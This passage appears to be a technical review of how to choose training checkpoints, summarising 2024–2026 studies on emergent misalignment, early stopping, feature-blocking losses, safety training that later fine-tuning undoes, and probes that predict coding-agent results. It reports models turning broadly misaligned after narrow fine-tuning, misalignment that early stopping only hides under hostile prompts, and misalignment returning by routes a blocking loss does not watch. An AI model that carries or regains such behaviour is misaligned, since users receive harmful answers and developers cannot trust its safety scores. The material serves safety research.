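Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy. This comparison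 separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both random seeds, and three more showed it with one. The two consistent models both have more than 200 billion parameters, so a developer who first tested the same fine-tuning on a small model might see no problem.

For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint with no significant misalignment. To measure how much of the task that checkpoint had learned, they tested how insecure its code was on held-out examples.

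| Run | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment (of 40 steps) | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by then. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

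The timing was different when they trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the total drop in training loss, and no checkpoint that kept 90% of the progress avoided misalignment. This may be because medical advice is closer to the subjects of the test. But the two averages also measure progress differently, using skill for code and loss for medicine. The code results therefore show that checkpoints with similar skill can differ in safety, but only suggest the same for checkpoints with similar loss.

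### How safe were the early checkpoints?

"No significant misalignment" is a weak definition of safe, because a checkpoint can pass just by having noisy scores. With one seed, the insecure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points lower than the secure-code copy. Schreiber and Goldstein counted that run as unaffected because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but they counted Qwen3-235B as misaligned with a smaller difference of 1.02 points. They also worked backwards from the end of training and kept the first checkpoint that passed, which gives every late checkpoint a chance to pass by luck.

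The scores are also uncertain. When GPT-4.1-mini rescored 100 completions, its agreement with Claude was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly below the usual minimum of 0.667. The two judges ranked the completions in a broadly similar order, so their disagreement matters more for borderline checkpoints than for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference by the end of training was 3 to 4 points.

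Schreiber and Goldstein then gave two of the early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained model. Under several hostile instructions, the early Qwen3-235B checkpoint gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% than to the secure-code copy's 21% to 27%. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen.

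A single safety test can also miss harm that another would find. Training on insecure code lowered truthfulness in 13 runs and scores on the sentence test in seven, but it lowered both in only five. Early stopping avoided the drop in truthfulness in 11 of the 13 runs. In the other two, the drop began before the model had learned 6% of the task.

### Misalignment that returns with longer training

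Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give a clearer example of similar loss with different safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which made 40% of its answers on other subjects misaligned, up from 0%. They then found 20 internal features that could both cause and reverse the misalignment when they changed them artificially. In a second round of fine-tuning from the original model, they minimised

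$$L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{block}}$$

where $L_{\text{block}}$ penalises any change in those features in the harmful direction, compared with the original model.

The best version applied the penalty at layer 20 and kept all later layers fixed. Misalignment after one epoch fell from 38% to 3%, while the SFT loss and the model's skill at giving bad financial advice were no worse. A developer comparing the two models by SFT loss would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

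With more epochs, the misalignment came back. In one run, it reached about 32% after two epochs, although $L_{\text{block}}$ stayed close to zero throughout. So even a loss designed to track this danger stopped being informative once training optimised against it for long enough. The same happens when a language model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

To find out how the misalignment had returned, the researchers replaced the model's layer 20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token. The misaligned answers disappeared, even though the later layers were unchanged. Other features at or before layer 20 were therefore probably having the same effect. Penalising 100 features, including some identified after the misalignment returned, kept misalignment lower but did not rule out its return through still other features.

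Both studies suggest that more fine-tuning increases the risk, but training length isn't the only factor. An eight-billion-parameter Llama became badly misaligned after one epoch of fine-tuning on bad financial advice, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant effect from fine-tuning models of that size on insecure code.

### When safety does follow the loss

Some apparent differences in safety between runs with similar loss are noise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They recorded the largest gap among pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better safety score.

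| Number of test questions | Largest gap, out of 100 points |
|---|---|
| 24 | 10 to 19 |
| 200 or more | 1.5 to 4 |

With only 24 questions, some schedules could easily have seemed to produce much safer models at the same loss, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared with more questions. On 320 questions about harmfulness, training loss correlated with the safety scores at 0.75 to 0.84. Because the training examples were harmful, models with lower loss tended to be less safe, and a developer who picked the model with the lowest loss would have tended to pick the least safe one.

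This is good evidence that changing the learning-rate schedule alone doesn't produce models with similar loss but different safety, at least for one model and one dataset. The BLOCK-EM models differed in their training objective, which is a bigger change. Pretraining differences can also matter. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models of artificial rule systems were pretrained on one of two curricula, then fine-tuned on the same well-behaved examples. Their fine-tuning losses followed similar paths, and afterwards they all behaved well when they wrote freely. But when given prompts designed to draw out rule-breaking, models from one curriculum broke the rules more often than models from the other.

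### Swings during pretraining

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run can also differ in ways that don't show up in the loss or ordinary benchmarks. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the Olmo 3 and Apertus models on prompts that contain a misleading pattern. In one test, the prompt lists simple sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, while one that follows the pattern after three sums answers 4.

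The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings appeared in tests of whether models could ignore common misconceptions or connect facts about a person's life. Meanwhile, the pretraining loss and the scores on ten common datasets looked stable.

Block and colleagues found sudden changes between neighbouring checkpoints of a simulated walker, but averaging the weights steadied it. The swings in Olmo 3 seem different, since one more training step hardly changed the answers and averaging five checkpoints only reduced the swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small trial, they continued pretraining on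 data chosen to favour one or the other, and the model's answers settled in the intended direction.

Emergent misalignment also varied across pretraining checkpoints. After the same fine-tuning on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. A developer who tests a fine-tuning dataset on one checkpoint can't assume the result holds for the next.

To see whether the swings affect the finished model, Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model the same later training. The safety comparison used SFT on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples. The reasoning comparison used SFT on maths, followed by a test on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

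| | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Withstood an attack on its safety training | 53% | 21% |
| GPQA score after training on maths | 36.3% | 29.8% |

The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final ones from pretraining and mid-training. Catastrophic overtraining is an unlikely explanation, because the model was trained on only about 150 tokens per parameter, far fewer than for the small models that got worse.

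The safety difference is large, but the evidence comes from very few checkpoints. The researchers picked these two because one did consistently well on their tests and the other consistently badly, and they added only a few neighbouring checkpoints for comparison. This is a sensible way to check whether a difference exists, but it can't show how well the tests would rank a typical set of candidates. Some of the GPQA gap may also be luck, because GPQA has only a few hundred questions.

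Most checkpoints would also be harder to classify, because a checkpoint that did well on one test often did badly on another. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation was only 0.43. Wen and colleagues tried to predict these differences from measures of the model's internal complexity, including its sharpness. Picking the best layer for each measure gave average correlations between 0.35 and 0.56, but random values reached 0.4 by the same method.

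### Drifting back towards pretraining behaviour

Two checkpoints can also be equally safe now but differ in how easily later fine-tuning undoes their safety. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, and they call this tendency elasticity. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best safety score could therefore pick the one whose safety is easiest to undo.

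The initial fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in those pretrained on 2 trillion, which fits the other evidence that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing several datasets at once. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the KL divergence from each older dataset rises in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, a disturbance that adds 0.0001 to the divergence on pretraining text adds about 0.1 on the safety data. Held-out loss on general text would barely change while the model lost its safety training. But the theorem assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

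Ji and colleagues also report that training a model's later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gives a lower loss than the reverse. This is weaker evidence for elasticity, because the two losses are measured on different texts, which may differ in entropy.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound differently. In the simplest version of their model, its direction and strength depend on

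$$-a\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-a)\sum_i n_i^2$$

where $a$ is the probability of an aligned response, and $p_i$ and $n_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ within aligned and non-aligned responses. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and non-aligned responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. If aligned responses are also spread over ten tokens, the total is −0.08. If they use only two, it is −0.44, so a model that has learned a narrow set of safe responses is easier to push back. When $a$ is low, the total can be positive, and a misaligned model is pulled towards alignment.

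This account doesn't require a special pull towards pretraining. Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost their safe behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it, which such a pull alone would not explain. But their formula describes only small updates and assumes that training on one prompt has a roughly constant effect on another.

Later fine-tuning doesn't always undo safety training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that were trained further on multiple-choice questions and Python code stayed about as aligned as they were at the end of post-training. Ji and colleagues used data that directly opposed the safety training, so their models may have been following the new examples rather than returning to old behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training examples differ in how much reversion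 they cause. Taking checkpoints with different amounts of safety training and fine-tuning them all on the same harmless data would help separate the two explanations. If the safest checkpoints still lost the most safety, unsafe examples could not be the whole cause.

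## Which signals should guide the choice of checkpoint?

The best signal depends on what the checkpoint is for. Held-out loss and other quick measurements are good enough to discard weak candidates. Choosing between strong ones requires testing the model's own responses and, if more training follows, running a short trial of the next stage. Even then, the difference between two good checkpoints is often smaller than the error in measuring it.

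### A pretraining checkpoint to build on

| Signal | Cost | Evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | One pass over fixed text | Predicts average benchmark scores across model sizes | Can keep falling while fine-tuned results get worse |
| Loss on key steps of the target task | One pass, after preparing the text | Ranked ten base models well on coding | Untested on neighbouring checkpoints |
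| Benchmarks without fine-tuning | Hours of testing | Few-shot scores picked the better of two models about 70% of the time | Some have no relation to the final use |
| Sharpness | Several passes with altered weights | Rises along with forgetting in small models | Did not reliably predict transfer in chemistry models |
| Trial round of SFT | A short training run, plus tests | Measures the next stage directly | A single learning rate can be unfair to later checkpoints |
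| Safety and generalisation tests | Sampling and judging | Exposed large swings that the loss did not show | One test often disagrees with another |

Common benchmarks can be poor predictors of performance in specialised uses. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on knowledge benchmarks and the scores of their instruction-tuned versions on HealthBench, a test of health advice.

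Some proxies can forecast later checkpoints of the same run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to early post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think and extrapolated to nearly twice the compute. The average error was 3.8% of the proxy's range, and the best proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. However, ranking checkpoints from across a run is easier than ranking neighbouring checkpoints at the end of it.

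### Predicting coding agents from base models

A coding agent fixes software by editing files and running commands over many steps. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict how well base models would do this after post-training. Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. Running base models on it directly didn't help, because most can't reliably write valid commands. Five of the six models solved no issues. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth of the six.

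The researchers therefore collected successful attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They replayed each attempt to find the decisive step, the first edit after which the tests passed. Then they gave each base model everything before that step and applied three probes.

Decisive-action bits-per-byte is the measure the Olmo 3 team used, computed on the successful edit. It leaves out the fixed formatting around each command, which a base model may not have learned. At 0.100 bits per byte, a 200-byte edit has a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. At 0.149, the probability is about one in 930 million.

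Patch MCQ is a multiple-choice test. The model sees the successful edit alongside three that failed the tests, and its answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. The researchers ask each question with the options in four different orders and average the results, so a preference for one letter cancels out.

Prefix-conditioned pass@K is pass@k measured from just before the decisive step. The model continues from that point for up to three steps, and the task's tests check the result.

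The table shows how well each measurement ranked ten base models by their post-trained scores. The probes used attempts at a different benchmark, DeepSWE.

| Measurement on the base model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Decisive-action bits-per-byte | 0.964 |
| Bits-per-byte over every step | 0.915 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a larger project) | 0.830 |
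| MBPP (writing short programs) | 0.091 |
| HumanEval (writing single functions) | −0.394 |

The probe with the highest correlation is a held-out imitation loss. Unlike ordinary validation loss, it is measured only on edits that solved a problem, each in a realistic context. When held-out loss misleads, the choice of text may therefore be part of the reason.

It also takes much less compute than sampling. Pass@32 on 120 tasks requires 3,840 attempts per model, each followed by a run of the project's tests, although 16 attempts per task worked equally well. Problems during sampling can also make a model look weak. One model scored zero when the server was overloaded and 0.347 on a clean run.

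The high correlations partly reflect how different the ten models were. Their post-trained scores ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%, and even a flawed test can rank such a varied group. Yu and colleagues audited the software questions in an older benchmark, APTBench, and judged 43% of them invalid, yet its software score had a rank correlation of 0.879 with the same results. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for RepoBench's 0.830 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.96, so the probes' advantage over it could be due to chance. Pass@32 put two of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, and in both pairs the final scores differed by no more than about two points, as late checkpoints from one run often do.

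Each developer had also post-trained its model differently, so the researchers gave three of the base models the same SFT, with 1,000 steps on 16.8 billion tokens. For these models, the probes used attempts at a third benchmark, SWE-Pro.

| Base model | Score after SFT | Bits-per-byte | Patch MCQ | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5% | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1% | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% |
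| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2% | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% |

All three probes ranked the three models correctly, but a random ranking would be right one time in six. The probes aren't independent tests either, because they measure the same models. When the attempts came from DeepSWE instead, bits-per-byte and Patch MCQ each ranked one pair of models in the wrong order. The experiment makes it less likely that differences in post-training explain the main result, but it can't show how accurate the probes are. Ranking five models would be a much harder test, with 120 possible orders. A more useful test for developers would apply the same SFT to several late checkpoints of a single pretraining run.

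### What developers of open models report

The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned candidate models before settling on a base, though it was comparing data mixtures for mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues describe five main rounds of tests, in which they trained a model on 100 billion tokens of a candidate mixture and tested it before and after brief SFT. Between the first and third rounds, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average after SFT barely changed, from 35.2 to 35.3. By the fifth round, the two averages were 53.1 and 37.3. Base scores alone would have overstated how much the third mixture improved on the first.

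Testing also took a lot of time. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checkpoint confirmation.

The *SLAI T-Rex* developers, who also tried SFT from their candidates, looked for stable training and little damage to general abilities as well.

### An SFT checkpoint to release

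If no more training follows, the last checkpoint is hard to beat on accuracy. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from each of 60 short SFT runs on maths, and tested each choice on questions that weren't used to make it.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation questions beat choosing the one with the lowest loss by 0.71 percentage points. But it beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35). Another rule, which needs no reference answers, picks the checkpoint that most often agrees with the most common answer across all checkpoints. It beat the last checkpoint by 0.15 points, which could also be due to chance. A repeat with 12 new runs on commonsense questions showed the same pattern.

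The search-agent results in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* are similar. In all 12 runs on full demonstrations, the last checkpoint scored within 1.2 points of the best one.

| Signal | Cost | Evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | One pass over fixed text | Suits uses that need accurate probabilities | Often picks too early a checkpoint |
| Task success on own responses | Sampling and checking | Beat loss by 0.7 to 1.1 points | No clear gain over the last checkpoint |
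| Agreement between checkpoints | Sampling only | Beat loss by 0.9 to 1.1 points | Can favour a shared mistake |
| Reward-model score | Sampling and scoring | Rose along with human ratings for InstructGPT | Misleads once training optimises against it |
| Safety tests | Sampling and judging | Separated models with similar task skill | Small tests miss rare harm |

Choosing the last checkpoint by default is risky because it can behave worse than earlier ones. Some models trained on insecure code became misaligned only after learning most of the task, so a developer with a narrow dataset should run safety tests on earlier checkpoints too.

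### An SFT checkpoint for reinforcement learning

| Signal | Cost | Evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | One pass over fixed text | Rank correlation of at least 0.90 with final maths results | Unsuitable across different datasets or loss functions |
| Single-answer accuracy | A few samples per problem | Fair guide in maths | Its favourite was the worst start in coding |
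| Pass@64 | At least 64 samples per problem | Best or nearly best predictor in maths | Uninformative if most problems are easy |
| Entropy | A pass over the test prompts | Higher values went with better starts in coding | Rises if probability spreads to useless tokens |
| Prevalence and reward of a behaviour | A few dozen scored groups | Predicts which behaviours will spread | Depends on the reward the developer will use |
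| Short trial run | Tens or hundreds of training steps | Entropy ten steps in predicted coding results better than entropy at the start | The fastest starter may not finish best |

Pass@64 on hard problems is the best single signal here if the developer has enough compute for the sampling. But it measures only correctness, so the developer also needs separate safety tests before and after the trial run.

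### An SFT checkpoint for preference optimisation

| Signal | Cost | Evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | One pass over fixed text | Little direct evidence | More SFT helped a coding task but not chat |
| Win rate before DPO | Sampling and judging | Measures the current model's chat quality | DPO reversed the order of three models |
| Probability of the rejected responses | One pass over the preference pairs | Very low values make squeezing more likely in theory | Untested as a way to choose checkpoints |
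| Spread of reward-model scores | Sampling and scoring | A wider spread sped up learning | The model may learn the reward model's mistakes faster |
| Trial of DPO | One short training run | Measures the outcome itself | Longer training may change the order |

The trial is the natural choice because DPO is fairly quick. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their largest model with a full set of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, while the original reinforcement learning runs took about five days. A developer who has enough compute for one DPO run often has enough for three, and can then evaluate the finished models, including their safety.

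### Why the best-looking checkpoint disappoints

The checkpoint with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. Suppose that the true scores of $n$ checkpoints have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint is

$$\text{apparent lead} = m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \frac{m_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

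where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for 12 checkpoints. The table assumes that $\tau$ is one percentage point and that accuracy is near 50%.

| Test questions | Noise $\sigma$ | Apparent lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

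Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, so some of the noise cancels when they are compared. This makes the problem milder than the table suggests, but it is still serious. Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of their test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half.

Evaluating checkpoints on more questions improves the choice, but only a second held-out set gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint. The Olmo 3 team did not run four of its benchmarks until the model was ready for release. Such a set works only once, because a developer who dislikes the result and goes back for another checkpoint is then using the set for selection.

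Extra questions don't remove seed noise, the variation between training runs that differ only in their random choices. Averaging several runs reduces it, but repeating pretraining takes too much compute for most teams. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) used three seeds for only one comparison in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Elsewhere they averaged scores over the second half of each run and called a gain stable if it was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't measure variation between runs.

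Some benchmarks are too noisy to help choose a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues compared how much scores varied across the last 50 checkpoints of an older model with how much they varied across ten other models. They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no".

### A worked example with 12 checkpoints

Suppose a team has saved checkpoints from four epochs of each of three SFT runs, A, B and C. The runs used the same data, but the learning rate increased from A to C. The next stage is reinforcement learning on maths, and the public will use the final model. The team has 1,000 GPU-hours to choose a checkpoint. All values below are made up.

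| Step | Tested | GPU-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss and a quick task test | 12 checkpoints | 2 | 24 |
| Pass@64 and safety tests | 6 checkpoints | 30 | 180 |
| Trial reinforcement learning, with tests | 3 checkpoints, 2 seeds each | 120 per run | 720 |
| New questions and safety prompts | 1 model | 30 | 30 |

The first step removes only clear failures. The three first-epoch checkpoints often break the answer format, A2 is poor on both measures, and C3 and C4 have a much higher loss than C2 with no gain in accuracy. The team would not discard a checkpoint over a small difference in loss. They then test the remaining six on 200 hard problems and 500 harmful requests.

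| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 41% | 82% | 6 |
| A4 | 43% | 83% | 7 |
| B2 | 44% | 86% | 5 |
| B3 | 47% | 85% | 8 |
| B4 | 49% | 79% | 6 |
| C2 | 45% | 84% | 31 |

The team rules out C2 on safety grounds because its 31 harmful responses are far more than chance would explain. The standard error of pass@64 is about 2.5 points, so the top few scores are effectively tied. The team takes B2 and B3, and adds B4 for comparison. B4 has the lowest pass@64, but the team would have used it without this testing because it is the last checkpoint of its run and has the best pass@1. Including it shows whether the extra testing was worthwhile.

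After the trial runs, the two seeds score 55% and 58% from B2, 57% and 58% from B3, and 50% and 52% from B4. The spread between seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5 points per run, and the difference between two averages of two runs has the same standard deviation. B3's one-point lead over B2 is therefore too small to show that it is better, while B4 is clearly behind. In the safety tests, the models trained from B2 give an average of 6 harmful responses in 500 and those from B3 give 19, so the team chooses B2.

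The team uses the last 30 GPU-hours to test one of the B2 trial models on new questions and safety prompts. Selection has not inflated these scores, so a large drop from the earlier ones would show that the team had been choosing based on noise. Finding no harmful responses in 500 would rule out only rates above about 0.6%, and the full run could still change the model's behaviour, so the team will have to repeat the safety tests after that run.

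### When plain validation loss is enough

Held-out loss is enough to forecast general capability when a developer scales up a known recipe with the same data and training objective. It is also enough to compare candidates trained this way when their losses are far apart, and to spot a run that has gone wrong. If an application uses the model's probabilities directly, as text compression does, loss on suitable text is the right measure of quality.

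Held-out loss can also be enough when choosing the wrong checkpoint would do little harm. In Chang and colleagues' maths runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was on average only 0.7 points less accurate than the last one. Still, a developer who couldn't sample responses would have done better there by keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no measurement.
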